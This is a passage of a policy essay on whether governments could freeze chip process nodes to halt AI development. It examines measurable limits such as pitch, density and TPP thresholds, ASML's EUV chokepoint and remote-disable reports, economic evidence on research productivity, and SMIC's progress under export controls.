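Pitch, the distance from one repeated feature to the next, is probably the easiest property of a process for an outsider to check. A well-equipped laboratory can buy a chip, cut it open and measure the spacing of its gates and finest wires without the manufacturer's cooperation.

Memory rules already use measurements of this kind. The subsidy rules count DRAM, a computer's ordinary working memory, as legacy if its half-pitch is greater than 18 nm. The export-control definition of December 2024 classes DRAM as advanced if one memory cell covers less than 0.0019 square micrometres. The usual cell covers six times the square of the half-pitch, which at 18 nm is 1,944 square nanometres, or about 0.0019 square micrometres, so the two limits are almost the same. But the area limit would also apply to a manufacturer that found a more compact layout without printing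 finer lines.

A cap on pitch doesn't cover gains from building upwards. Flash memory holds more data when manufacturers stack more layers, so the same export-control definition sets a limit of 128 layers. A logic manufacturer could also improve its chips at a constant pitch by adapting its circuit designs and process to each other. Samsung attributes half of the improvement in efficiency and performance at 2 nm to this work, according to IT之家. Chips would keep getting cheaper to run, and probably cheaper per FLOP, while every measured distance stayed the same.

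Transistor density is closer to what a freeze is meant to control, but the figure depends on which circuits are counted. TSMC's published "chip density" assumes a chip that is 50% logic, 30% fast on-chip memory and 20% analogue circuitry. By that measure A14 is 1.2 times as dense as N2, and for logic alone it is 1.23 times as dense. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) lets a foundry estimate a chip's transistor count by multiplying the density of its process by the area of the die, but warns that the estimate may be far above the true count. In close cases the foundry can count transistors from the design file, but with either method the regulator relies on the foundry's own data.

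A company at the density limit could put more dies in each package. TSMC now makes packages 5.5 times as large as the biggest area a lithography machine can expose at once. It plans to make packages 14 times as large as that area in 2028, each with about ten large computing dies and 20 stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Larger packages may save on servers and networking, but they don't make silicon cheaper.

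Governments could instead limit the lithography machine. The smallest half-pitch it can print in one exposure is

*k* × λ / NA

where λ is the wavelength of the light and NA the numerical aperture, a measure of how wide a cone of light the lens takes in. The factor *k* depends on the rest of the process and cannot go below 0.25. Today's standard EUV machines use a wavelength of 13.5 nm and an aperture of 0.33. With *k* at 0.3, they can print a half-pitch of about 12 nm. ASML's newer "High-NA" machines have an aperture of 0.55, which brings this down to about 7 nm. The aperture is part of the machine's specification, so a regulator could check it easily.

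US controls on DUV machines already use a calculated resolution, with a limit of 45 nm. The resolution is the wavelength multiplied by a constant, *k*, and divided by the aperture. The best DUV machines have a wavelength of 193 nm and an aperture of 1.35. If the rule sets *k* at 0.35, their resolution is 50 nm and the control doesn't cover them, but if it sets *k* at 0.25, their resolution is 36 nm and it does. The controls also limit overlay, the accuracy with which a machine lines up one layer with the next. Overlay matters for multiple patterning, which prints one layer in several passes to get finer lines than a single exposure allows.

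Banning High-NA machines to freeze manufacturing would affect the three companies very unequally. Intel plans to use them for 14A, starting in 2027 or 2028. Samsung needs them only for processes planned for 2030 and beyond, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung Foundry updates process roadmap to move 1.4nm node to 2029*. TSMC, the largest foundry, has no plans to use them through 2029, so it could carry out its whole published roadmap under the ban.

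### Performance, memory and the chips Nvidia redesigned

Export controls on AI chips mostly ignore the process and limit what the finished chip can do. Their main quantity is "total processing performance" (TPP):

TPP = operations per second, in trillions × bits per operation

BIS counts a multiplication and the addition that follows it as two operations, as manufacturers do. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scores about 16,000 (1,000 × 16). A B300 scores 36,000 in 8-bit arithmetic and about 56,000 in 4-bit, and BIS uses the highest score. The strictest controls apply to data-centre chips that score at least 4,800. They also apply to those that score at least 1,600 and have a "performance density" (the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres) of at least 5.92.

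Anyone with the chip can more or less measure this. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires independent American laboratories to test samples from every shipment of certain chips to China.

A cap on TPP, however, does not limit how cheap a chip can be. Suppose governments capped every chip at the H100's score of 16,000. Each of the two dies in a B300 scores about 28,000, so a designer could reach the cap with a little over half of one die and get about 1.75 times as many chips from every wafer as with full dies. Buyers who wanted more computation would buy more chips.

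A cap on performance density would prevent that saving, because more computation would need more silicon. But it would also have a loophole if governments copied the American definition, which counts the area of every logic die made with non-planar transistors. TSMC's 16 nm process is non-planar, and its wafers cost about a fifth as much as 3 nm wafers. A designer could add a cheap 16 nm die to the package to lower the official density without slowing the chip.

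Nvidia has shown how quickly a company can redesign its products around such limits. The first rule, in October 2022, controlled a chip only if it both scored at least 4,800 and exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia cut the connection speed of its A100 to 400 gigabytes per second, left its computing performance unchanged and sold it in China as the A800. It later did much the same with the H100. In October 2023, BIS dropped the connection-speed test and added a measure of performance density, which Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Expands Export Controls on Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* describes.

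Nvidia then designed the H20, which falls just short of both thresholds for the lower tier of controls. That tier starts at a score of 2,400, or at 1,600 for chips with a density of at least 3.2, and the H20 has a score of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9. The H20 also has more memory bandwidth than the H100. Memory bandwidth matters a great deal for running a trained model, but the rule did not measure it. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* says more generally that controls focused on processors had left high-bandwidth memory (HBM) underregulated.

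BIS has since added limits on memory. It controls HBM that delivers more than 2 gigabytes per second for each square millimetre of the stack. The limit doesn't apply to HBM packaged with a processor, which BIS regulates through the processor's score. The 2026 policy for China adds a limit of 6,500 gigabytes per second on the whole chip's memory bandwidth. Under a freeze, designers could respond to a bandwidth cap by keeping more data on the processor, or by using more chips with less memory each.

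The figures also change with politics. Under the same 2026 policy, BIS can consider licences for chips that score up to 21,000, more than four times the old threshold. Previously, it presumed that it would refuse them. Export controls can tolerate such changes because their purpose is to keep one country behind another, but a freeze meant to last for decades needs a fixed limit.

A cap could also apply to the combined performance of many chips. Under a rule that took effect in November 2026, exporters need a licence for chips going to a data centre that provides Chinese companies with a total TPP above 12 million, or about 750 H100s, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS counts linked data centres together. Buyers can't get around such a rule by using many small chips, but it only controls who uses computation and leaves manufacturers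 free to make it cheaper.

Wafers per month is a simpler quantity. Inspectors at the fab could count wafers as they came out and check the number against how many blank wafers suppliers had delivered. This would cap output rather than freeze the node, and a company could still get more computation out of each wafer. If the share of working chips on a wafer rose from 60% to 80%, the fab would sell a third more chips from the same number of wafers.

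### Products, machines or research

Governments would also have to decide at what stage of a process's development the ban applies. A ban on products would make it illegal to manufacture or sell chips that use a forbidden process. Rivals could check compliance by buying chips and examining them, so nobody would have to trust a company's records. But a company could still finish developing its next process, make test wafers and wait. If the agreement collapsed, it could begin volume production far sooner than if it had stopped its research.

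If governments ban machines, they have far fewer sales to watch. The ban would need to cover upgrades, spare parts and software, because a supplier can use software to unlock a better function in a machine it has already delivered. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024) applies the same controls to a software key as to the hardware or software it unlocks. The larger weakness is that companies can make so much progress with the machines they already have, as TSMC's roadmap shows.

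A ban on research, such as the one the MIRI draft outlines, could cover the refinements that the other two miss. But officials would find it hard to tell which research to forbid, because an engineer trying to reduce defects on N2 may run the same experiments as one developing its successor. A research ban would also come too late to stop A16.

In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) assess how ready governments are to enforce measures like these. They see no technical obstacle to confirming that a fab has shut down, because satellite images and electricity use would show it. They think that inspecting a working fab, or restricting its equipment and materials, would take significant effort. A node freeze would keep fabs running, so it would need the harder kind of inspection. Their own proposed moratorium would stop all production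 of new AI chips, which they expect rival states could verify easily.

A ban on products is probably the best basis for a freeze, because outsiders can check it. It would need to limit at least pitch, density and transistor structure. A ban on new kinds of machine could then make violations harder, but it would not be enough by itself.

### Can the law single out AI chips?

A narrower rule would cap only the parallel processors used for AI. The LessWrong proposal to ban faster SIMD chips contrasts them with the general-purpose processors that Intel and AMD make. The two categories overlap, because Intel's and AMD's processors have included SIMD instructions since the 1990s, and a phone chip contains both a graphics processor and a unit for running neural networks. Taken literally, a ban on faster SIMD hardware would cover nearly every modern processor.

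BIS avoids the problem by covering any chip with a digital processing unit that exceeds the thresholds, whatever its architecture. Its rule lists graphics, neural, vision and text processors only as examples. The thresholds separate phones from accelerators very well, because a phone's neural unit scores a few hundred and an H100 scores 16,000.

Graphics cards are harder to separate from AI chips. BIS exempts chips not designed or marketed for data centres, but only if they score below 4,800. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a card for video games, scored about 5,300, so Nvidia made a version for China that scores about 4,700. Three or four of those match the nominal performance of one H100, though they exchange data much more slowly. A cap low enough to make gaming cards useless for AI would also make them worse for games.

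Foundries face a similar problem, because they often don't know what a customer's chip is for. BIS tells them to presume that a chip made at 16/14 nm or below is a controlled AI chip. They can overcome the presumption if an approved designer vouches for the chip's performance, or if the packaged chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. But transistor counts don't separate AI chips from other chips. Apple's M3 Max, a laptop processor, has 92 billion transistors, more than the H100's 80 billion. BIS also expects ordinary chips to gain transistors, so the limit for chips without HBM rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. For designers in countries that need a licence for AI chips, the November 2026 rule removes some of these ways to overcome the presumption, so it relies more on who the designer is than on any property of the chip. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced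 Semiconductors* (2026) presents this change as a way to oversee companies that use foundries abroad.

A speed limit on all chips would avoid having to say which ones are for AI. A limit on clock speed, the number of steps a chip takes per second, would do little, because accelerators have improved mainly by doing more in each step. Under a limit on TPP, buyers could still combine many slower chips. Burns proposes limiting how tightly manufacturers pack transistors, mainly to save energy. He argues for "computational sufficiency", or no more computing power than people need, but leaves regulators to work out how much that is. For AI training, the answer would be a political decision about the halt itself, and a hospital or a weather service would give a different answer.

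## Could the few companies that make advanced chips be made to stop improving?

A ban on products works only if governments can make TSMC, Samsung and Intel obey it. Governments would have unusual leverage, because all three companies buy their most important machine from ASML, which depends on a few other firms for its hardest-to-make parts. Writers on AI policy call such a stage a chokepoint, because whoever controls its few suppliers controls everything downstream. Governments could fairly easily use these chokepoints to shut the leading fabs. A node freeze would be harder to enforce, because it has to keep the fabs running while stopping them from improving, and fabs use the same machines to make current chips and to develop better ones.

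### How an EUV machine works

DUV machines can send their light through glass lenses, but nearly everything absorbs EUV light, even air, as TRUMPF's *What EUV lithography is* explains. ASML therefore had to run the light through a vacuum chamber, use mirrors instead of lenses and find a new way to make the light.

According to ASML, a generator fires 50,000 droplets of molten tin into the chamber every second, at 70 metres per second. A weak laser pulse flattens each droplet into a pancake. A second pulse turns the pancake into a plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have lost many of their electrons, and the plasma gives off EUV light. Published figures for the plasma's temperature range from 220,000 °C (World of Photonics) to 500,000 °C (ASML).

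A mirror called the collector, shaped like the inside of a headlight, gathers this light and sends it into the scanner, the part of the machine that does the printing. Some of the tin splatters and would soon ruin the collector without protection. Bits&Chips' *Tracing the path of light through an EUV scanner* describes how flowing gas catches the stray tin, turns it into gaseous compounds and carries them away.

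In the scanner, a first group of mirrors shapes the beam and directs it onto the mask, a patterned mirror that holds the design for one layer of the chip. More mirrors shrink the pattern and project it onto the wafer, which is coated with a light-sensitive chemical called photoresist. The mask and the wafer each ride on a moving stage, and the two stages must stay synchronized to within a few nanometres while the beam sweeps across. The fab then develops the photoresist, etches the pattern into the wafer and starts on the next layer, of which a modern processor has dozens.

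Very little of the laser's energy reaches the wafer. The laser system delivers up to 40 kilowatts, which the light source turns into about 600 watts of EUV, according to heise online's *EUV Lithography*. ASML doesn't disclose how much of this reaches the wafer, but a very good EUV mirror reflects only about 70% of the light that hits it. Light in a standard machine is typically reflected eleven times, including once by the mask, which would leave about 2% (0.7^11), or 12 watts. A brighter source lets the machine expose each wafer faster, so ASML has spent years raising the power. It has tested a 1,000-watt source that fires three pulses at each of 100,000 droplets a second, and plans to have it ready for mass production by 2030.

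### Why nobody else makes one

ASML is hard to copy because a competitor would have to solve many difficult problems at once, not just learn one secret. One of these problems, tin splatter, helped delay EUV for years, and ASML did not ship its first machine for high-volume production until 2018. Nikon and Canon, its Japanese rivals in older kinds of lithography, gave up on EUV during its development.

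A rival would also need suppliers equivalent to ASML's. The German company Zeiss makes the mirrors, and PauseAI thinks that probably no other company could. ASML bought a stake of about 25% in Zeiss's chip business in 2016. Another German company, Trumpf, makes the lasers. In its annual report for 2025, ASML reports 5,100 suppliers, more than 44,000 employees and €4.7 billion in research and development spending.

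*If Anyone Builds It* estimates that copying this supply chain would probably take even a technologically advanced country more than ten years. That is a guess by people who want governments to use the chokepoint, though the history of EUV makes it reasonable. A ten-year lead would cover all of a five-year pause but only the first part of a halt lasting decades.

### How many machines exist

ASML had shipped more than 200 EUV machines by May 2024, at over €200 million each, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2024). ASML's *Financial performance* records sales of 44 EUV machines in 2024 and 48 in 2025. On its October earnings call, ASML said it expects to deliver about 65 standard EUV machines in 2026, according to 金融界's *ASML三季度净销售额创单季新高，部分客户就2029至2030年设备采购表达意向* (2026). On these figures, ASML will have shipped roughly 340 EUV machines by the end of 2026.

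High-NA machines are still rare. ASML sold two in 2024 and four in 2025. The two extra machines added about €0.7 billion to its sales, which suggests a price of around €350 million each. Tom's Hardware reports that Intel bought the first EXE:5200B, the production model. By the end of 2025, ASML's customers had run more than 400,000 wafers through High-NA machines, and heise online expects the machines to enter series production in 2027. Governments could therefore still stop this generation before the industry relies on it, although TSMC, as its roadmap shows, would be little affected for several years.

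The number of standard machines is growing fast. ASML planned to raise its capacity by 30% in 2027 and possibly by another 30% in 2028, and *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026) describes the pressure on the company to expand further. If deliveries grow in line with those plans, ASML will ship about 85 standard machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028, bringing the total to about 535 EUV machines.

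Each new machine is also faster than the one before. ASML's current standard model exposes 230 wafers an hour, up from 160 for its predecessor, and the 1,000-watt source should raise this to 330. This extra speed doesn't make the printed lines any finer, so a freeze on process nodes would still let ASML speed up its machines. Governments that wanted the company to stop improving altogether would need a second rule on throughput.

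### Six governments

The other advanced stages of the supply chain are almost as concentrated. The table combines PauseAI's list of chokepoints with the governments that have direct authority over each company.

| Stage | Main companies | Government |
|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML | Netherlands |
| Mirrors and lasers for EUV | Zeiss, Trumpf | Germany |
| Leading-edge chips | TSMC | Taiwan |
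| | Samsung | South Korea |
| | Intel | United States |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung | South Korea |
| | Micron | United States |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, ASE | Taiwan |
| Photoresist | JSR, Shin-Etsu, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo | Japan |
| | DuPont | United States |
| Silicon wafers | Shin-Etsu, Sumco | Japan |
| | Siltronic | Germany |

Taiwan has the largest share of chip manufacturing. *Taiwan at the Core* (Tung, 2026) puts it at more than 78% of the world foundry market, including chips on mature nodes. Tung represents Taiwan's government in Singapore and has an interest in showing how much the world needs the island, but PauseAI gives TSMC an even larger share, about 90%, of chips at 7 nm or better. SK Hynix leads in memory, and only two other companies make the most advanced HBM. All three use EUV machines, so ASML's position gives the Dutch government leverage over makers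 of memory as well as processors.

Six governments could together control every stage in the table, and they are on better terms with one another than parties to arms control usually are. The United States can also restrict companies outside its borders, because its export rules cover many foreign products that contain or depend on American technology. ASML, for instance, tested its 1,000-watt light source in San Diego. China is the main country outside the group, and its efforts to build its own lithography machines are a separate problem.

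Using most of these chokepoints to enforce a freeze, however, would also disrupt the production it permits. A supplier of silicon wafers can't tell whether TSMC will use them for N2, which the rule would allow, or for A16, which it might not. If Japan cut off photoresist, production of both would stop, and the same is true of standard EUV machines. Governments could cut off equipment without hurting legal production only if a forbidden process needs it and a permitted one doesn't, as with High-NA machines. For everything else, they would have to threaten to withhold wafers, parts or service from any company that broke the rule, and they would need a way to detect violations.

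### Control over machines already sold

Export licences let a government control sales. The Dutch government has never let ASML sell an EUV machine to China, and it could also refuse licences for sales to other countries. But licences don't affect the 340 machines that customers already have or will soon have, and control over those depends on maintenance.

An EUV machine needs constant attention, and people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the machines soon stop working without ASML's spare parts. How soon depends on which part fails first. According to Bits&Chips, the collector mirror usually lasts well over a year, and the chamber is modular so that engineers can clean it. Some customers, including TSMC, also have joint service contracts under which their own staff do part of the routine work. A company that expected to lose ASML's help could train more of its people and stock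 up on parts, which might keep its machines going for months, though keeping them going for a decade looks very unlikely.

ASML's revenue reflects its close relationship with the fabs that use its machines. It earned €8.2 billion from service and upgrades in 2025, a quarter of its sales. *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter* (Nordqvist, 2026) puts the figure for the third quarter of 2026 at €3.29 billion. Some of this revenue comes from upgrades that a fab could do without, so these figures overstate the cost of keeping the machines running.

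ASML can reportedly also disable the machines remotely. According to the Bloomberg report, which relied on anonymous sources, ASML reassured the Dutch government of this after American officials asked what would happen to the machines if China invaded Taiwan. TNW (2024) adds that the company could do this through the software updates that the machines need during maintenance. ASML declined to comment, and nobody has publicly tested the system. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, had hinted at something similar in 2023 when he told CNN that an invasion would leave TSMC's factory "non-operable".

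PauseAI takes the report to mean that the pause button already exists in some important ways. That is fair for a shutdown, but a freeze is harder to enforce this way because turning off a machine also ends its lawful production. TSMC's machines make the processors for a large share of the world's phones and computers, so a government that switched them off over a 6% increase in density would do enormous damage to punish a minor offence. The threat would be credible against an invader or a company that openly defied the agreement, but not against a company that improved its process a little each year and described the changes as repairs.

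A milder penalty would suit a freeze better. ASML could withhold upgrades or delay new machines while inspectors investigated a suspected breach. ASML says its planned capacity will fall short of demand in 2027 and 2028, and some customers have expressed interest in orders for 2029 and 2030. A chipmaker that lost its place in the queue would be hurt immediately, though consumers would hardly notice.

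### How quickly would progress stop?

Governments might not have to stop every improvement if progress would fade without constant, extensive research. Gwern relies on this assumption in *Slowing Moore's Law* when he predicts that prices would soon level off without research.

Four economists measured how much effort the law requires. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, treated the growth rate of transistor density as the product of two things:

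growth rate = research productivity × research effort

Density had grown by about 35% a year since the early 1970s, doubling roughly every two years, while the research effort behind it had risen 18-fold. Each unit of research was therefore contributing an eighteenth as much to growth as it once had, so research productivity had fallen by nearly 7% a year, halving about every ten years.

If this pattern holds, governments could slow Moore's law without banning anything. If they only stopped research budgets from growing, annual growth in density would drop from its recent rate of about 16% to about 8% after ten years. If they also cut research effort by nine-tenths, growth would be below 1% a year by then. Companies would also save a lot of money. ASML's research spending rose by 9% in 2025, and Gwern puts the cost of a leading fab at $1.5 billion in 1998 and more than $32 billion for one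 that TSMC plans for 2028.

But the effect would be slow to arrive, because TSMC has already done much of the research for the processes it plans to introduce up to 2029.

The equation also measures effort by what companies spend on researchers, and AI is changing how much research that money buys. ASML says it uses AI to bring new products to market sooner and to support its engineers, and it has invested €1.3 billion in the French AI company Mistral. Most proposals for a halt would let people keep using existing AI systems. With these systems, a tenth of today's engineers might achieve considerably more than a tenth of today's progress. A cap on research budgets is therefore a weaker tool in 2026 than it would have been when Bloom and colleagues did their work.

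### Fires, power cuts and the Thai floods

Nobody has ever deliberately frozen a chip process, so Gwern looked for accidents that might show how easily progress stops. In July 1993 an explosion at a Sumitomo Chemical plant in Japan cut off most of the world's supply of a resin used to package memory chips. Reports at the time put the share at 60%, and a later analyst put it above 90%. The price of memory on the open market rose from $39 to $89 per megabyte in four weeks. In 2010 a voltage drop interrupted power at a Toshiba memory fab for about 0.07 seconds. The fab took two days to recover fully, and the world's flash memory output fell by 7.5% that quarter.

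These cases show that the industry is fragile, which would help a government that wanted to shut it down, but they are weak evidence about whether a freeze would work. Manufacturers found plenty of substitutes for the Sumitomo resin within a week. The memory shortage lasted until the end of 1995, but the analyst Gwern quotes thought other causes kept it going.

Gwern's best example is the hard drive. In October 2011, floods hit the centre of Thailand's hard-drive industry, which made about a quarter of the world's drives. Gwern had bought a 1.5-terabyte drive for $51 that March. He assumed that the price of storage halves every year, a rule known as Kryder's law, and so expected the same capacity to cost about $25 a year later. He found that it cost about $100, double what he had paid, and concluded that the floods had set progress back by two years.

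He then waited to see whether manufacturers would catch up, since their researchers had presumably kept working while the factories were under water. Starting from the August 2012 price of $150 for a 3-terabyte drive, he forecast how the price would fall if Kryder's law resumed without any catch-up. The last column converts the storage per dollar he later found into a price for the same drive.

| Date | Forecast for 3 terabytes | Actual price |
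|---|---|---|
| March 2013 | $113 | $134 |
| August 2013 | $75 | $129 |
| March 2014 | $56 | $100 |
| August 2014 | $38 | $91 |

There was no catching up, and prices fell even more slowly than the rate he had thought normal. Backblaze, which stores backups on very large numbers of hard drives, had a similar experience. It paid about 4 cents per gigabyte just before the floods and up to 6 cents afterwards, and did not see 4 cents again until September 2013.

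Another possible explanation, which Gwern himself offers, is that mergers around the same time left only three hard drive manufacturers, and three companies have less reason to undercut one another than a dozen do. Backblaze also wondered whether the two largest, Seagate and Western Digital, had been slow to recover because each was absorbing a big acquisition, and whether customers were moving to tablets, which don't use hard drives.

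Backblaze's figures also cast doubt on the forecast itself. Its cost per gigabyte fell by 45% in the two years before January 2011, or about 26% a year, which is far less than half. After the floods, between August 2012 and August 2014, the actual prices in the table fell only a little more slowly, by about 22% a year. The forecasts failed mainly because Kryder's law was too optimistic. The clear slowdown came between 2015 and 2017, when Backblaze's costs fell by only about 14% a year. A flood that ended in 2011 is a poor explanation for that. Mergers or the difficulty of packing more data onto a disk are better explanations.

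Gwern's argument holds up only on the two lost years. The industry never made up that time, so a temporary interruption did leave storage permanently more expensive than it would otherwise have been. But the floods destroyed factories without disrupting research, so they resemble an output cap more than a node freeze. The case therefore provides little evidence about what happens when companies may build as many factories as they like but may not improve the product.

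### Why would the producers agree?

The companies have more to lose from a freeze than ever before. ASML told investors in 2024 that its annual sales might reach €44 billion to €60 billion by 2030. It now expects sales of €44 billion to €45 billion in 2026, which would reach the low end of that range four years early. It made a profit of almost €5 billion in the third quarter.

A node freeze would threaten only part of this. ASML attributes the growth in its sales of machines for making processors to the demand for AI chips and to its customers' preparations for their next nodes. A freeze would end those preparations, but fabs could still expand to meet the demand for AI chips. TSMC might even do well, because it would have the best permitted process, its customers would have no better supplier, and it could stop spending tens of billions of dollars on the next process. Gwern suspected that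 hard-drive manufacturers had begun to behave like a cartel, and a node freeze would give chipmakers a legal version of the same arrangement. An output cap would hurt ASML far more, because few customers would need new machines.

Samsung and Intel would view a freeze on new nodes differently. Both trail TSMC and hope to overtake it with a future process, and a freeze would take that chance away. Intel in particular has staked a great deal on its 14A process.

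The companies' home governments also have an interest in their progress. The United States took a stake of about 10% in Intel in August 2025, so it would be restraining a company it partly owns, and Congress had already set aside tens of billions of dollars to subsidise new fabs. Gwern put Samsung at about a fifth of South Korea's economy when he wrote. ASML was Europe's most valuable technology company in 2024. Taiwan also has a security interest. Tung calls the island's chip industry an anchor of the world's digital infrastructure and links the security of that supply to peace in the Taiwan Strait. If the leading edge stopped moving, other countries could gradually learn to make the same chips, and they would have less reason to defend Taiwan.

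Gwern compared control of chip fabs to control of nuclear weapons, which has worked much better than most people expected in the 1940s. In an online exchange about his proposal, a critic replied that the Non-Proliferation Treaty suited the five countries that already had the bomb, because it let them keep it and form a cartel against everyone else. A limit on Moore's law would restrict the countries that lead the industry, as well as every country that wants to buy better computers. In that respect it resembles a treaty on carbon emissions more than one on nuclear weapons.

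Gwern answered that chips are harder to make than bombs. A country that wanted to keep Moore's law going on its own would have to do the equivalent of building ever larger bombs every couple of years, without the foreign suppliers that today's chipmakers depend on. He is probably right that outsiders would struggle to break a freeze, but that doesn't explain why the insiders would sign one.

The objection is weaker if governments have already agreed to halt AI. A government that accepts the MIRI researchers' view of superintelligence would be giving up faster chips to protect itself, and the next process node would be a modest extra sacrifice compared with the value of the AI industry it had just restrained. Without such an agreement, the critic seems right, because no producing country would have any reason to hold back its own chip industry.

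### Newcomers and other ways to print a chip

The number of companies making the most advanced chips has been shrinking for decades, but several projects could reverse this. Rapidus, which Japanese companies founded in 2022 with heavy state support, is aiming for volume production of 2 nm chips in 2027. Elon Musk wants to build a huge fab called Terafab to supply his own companies. More foundries would mean more places to inspect and more owners to persuade. But they would not weaken the chokepoint at ASML as long as they bought its machines, and Rapidus has already installed one.

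Other companies are working on lithography itself. The American start-up xLight wants to replace the tin plasma with a free-electron laser, which makes light by sending fast electrons through a row of magnets. It intends to connect this source to ASML's scanners, so success would make ASML's machines more productive, and the industry would still depend on them.

Canon and Substrate present a more serious challenge. Since 2023, Canon has sold a nanoimprint machine, which presses a pattern into the resist with a stamp and so needs neither EUV light nor Zeiss mirrors. Canon says the machine can print features fine enough for a 5 nm process. But the stamp has to touch the wafer, so dirt and wear can spoil the pattern, and chipmakers have been slow to trust the method for processors. Substrate, a start-up in San Francisco, said in October 2025 that it had printed very fine patterns with X-rays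 from a particle accelerator. It plans to run its own fabs and hopes to begin production in 2028. Printing good patterns in a laboratory is a long way from making millions of working chips, as ASML's own history shows. But if either method matured, Dutch export licences would not be enough to enforce a freeze. Canon is in Japan and Substrate is in the United States, and both countries are among the six that would have to join a freeze anyway.

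A freeze might make catching up easier. TSMC's competitors now have to match a company that keeps improving, and many have given up because each new node cost more than the last. If progress stopped at 2 nm, Rapidus and anyone else with enough money and patience could eventually reach it. They would know that the process works, they could hire people who had run it, and no new generation would make their investment obsolete. The same would apply to a country trying to copy today's EUV machines. *If Anyone Builds It* suggests that copying them would take a little over ten years. If so, a halt that began in 2027 would lose its best chokepoint around 2040, and inspectors would then have to watch considerably more than three companies.

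## Have export controls on China shown that a country can be held back?

The closest thing to a test of a freeze began in 2019, when the Dutch government stopped ASML from shipping an EUV machine to China. Since then, the United States and its allies have tried to keep China on older processes. The controls have left China about five years behind TSMC and very short of AI chips, but they haven't stopped it from improving.

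### What the controls cover

In late 2020, American rules stopped TSMC from supplying one of its largest customers, Huawei, the phone and telecoms company that now leads China in AI chip design. In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted sales to China of AI chips and the equipment for making them. The United States and the Netherlands added the better DUV machines in 2023, and the United States added HBM in December 2024. Each step gave Chinese companies a reason to stock up before the next. Epoch AI estimates that they had stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM before the HBM rule took effect, enough for one to two million of Huawei's AI chips.

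Washington has also loosened its own rules. In December 2025, President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, according to Tom's Hardware. American officials approved sales to ten Chinese companies in May 2026, but Forkast reports that the deals then stalled because Beijing hadn't cleared them. The rule of November 2026 tightened controls again. Besides limiting remote access to chips, it requires licences for most AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because officials fear that buyers there will pass them on, according to Morrison Foerster. The export controls therefore show what happens under leaky rules that keep changing, though a treaty might not do much better.

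### A denser process without EUV

The strongest evidence about Chinese manufacturing comes from teardowns of finished chips. Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest foundry, was shipping 7 nm chips by 2022. It used an improved version of the process, N+2, to make chips for a Huawei phone in 2023, and another, N+3, for a phone that went on sale in late 2025. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) reports a teardown of the later phone's processor at a laboratory run by the research firm SemiAnalysis. It found 113 million transistors per square millimetre, slightly more than the 108 million of TSMC's N6, an improved 7 nm process that uses some extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography.

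Press reports had described N+3 as a 5 nm process. *Innovation under Pressure* (2026), an essay in *American Affairs*, mentions a rumour that any real 5 nm chips were coming from TSMC through intermediaries. A later teardown, TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed*, attributes the process to SMIC and finds it much less dense than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. TSMC passed N+3's density in 2020, when it introduced 5 nm, so SMIC is about five years behind.

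SMIC got this far with DUV machines and multiple patterning. In a single exposure, the best DUV machines can print lines no closer than about 72 nm apart. To go finer, a fab prints widely spaced ridges, coats their sides with a thin film and removes the ridges. Each ridge leaves two thin walls, so the spacing halves. Repeating the process with the walls as the new ridges halves the spacing again. N+3's finest wires are 32.5 nm apart, which is too close for one round, so SMIC needs two. The equivalent wires in N6 are about 40 nm apart, so one round is enough.

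Every extra round adds steps, cost and chances for layers to be misaligned. STEEL Team and colleagues judge that SMIC pays more than TSMC did for about the same density. Huawei's processor also uses a lot of power. Apple's low-power core does 20% more work than Huawei's fastest core while using 1 watt instead of 4.5, which makes it more than five times as efficient. The difference is due partly to Apple's newer process and partly to its better design.

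Still, SMIC has kept increasing the density of its chips. From N+2 to N+3, the height of a standard cell (the basic block of a chip's layout) fell from 252 to 228 nm, and the distance between gates fell from about 63 to 57 nm, so 22% more cells fit in the same area. That took about two years, which means SMIC increased density by roughly 10% a year without EUV, nearly two-thirds of TSMC's recent rate of about 16%.

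Evidence on yield, the share of chips that work, is much weaker. *Innovation under Pressure* describes the yields of Huawei's large AI dies as low but gives no percentage. It repeats an analyst's assumption of 30 good dies per wafer, which would mean a yield of under 40%, since a wafer fits about 80 dies of the size Huawei used in 2025 (665 square millimetres).

Huawei's next design suggests that yield was indeed a problem, because the company shrank each die to about 400 square millimetres. If defects fall at random, the yield is

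*e*^(−*D* × *A*)

where *D* is the number of defects per square centimetre and *A* the area of the die. Thirty good dies out of 80 would put *D* at about 0.15. At that rate, 55% of the smaller dies would work, and each wafer would provide almost 60% more working silicon.

Estimates of volume also come mainly from industry sources. The essay puts SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below at about 70,000 wafers a month, and estimates that fabs run by Huawei and another foundry, Hua Hong, could bring the total close to 100,000 by the end of 2026. According to STEEL Team and colleagues, SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong on the government's orders, so sanctions aimed at SMIC alone will have less effect. *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles* (Ma, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, reports record quarterly revenue of $3.19 billion, but most of SMIC's business is in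 older kinds of chip.

### Huawei's chips and the shortage of memory

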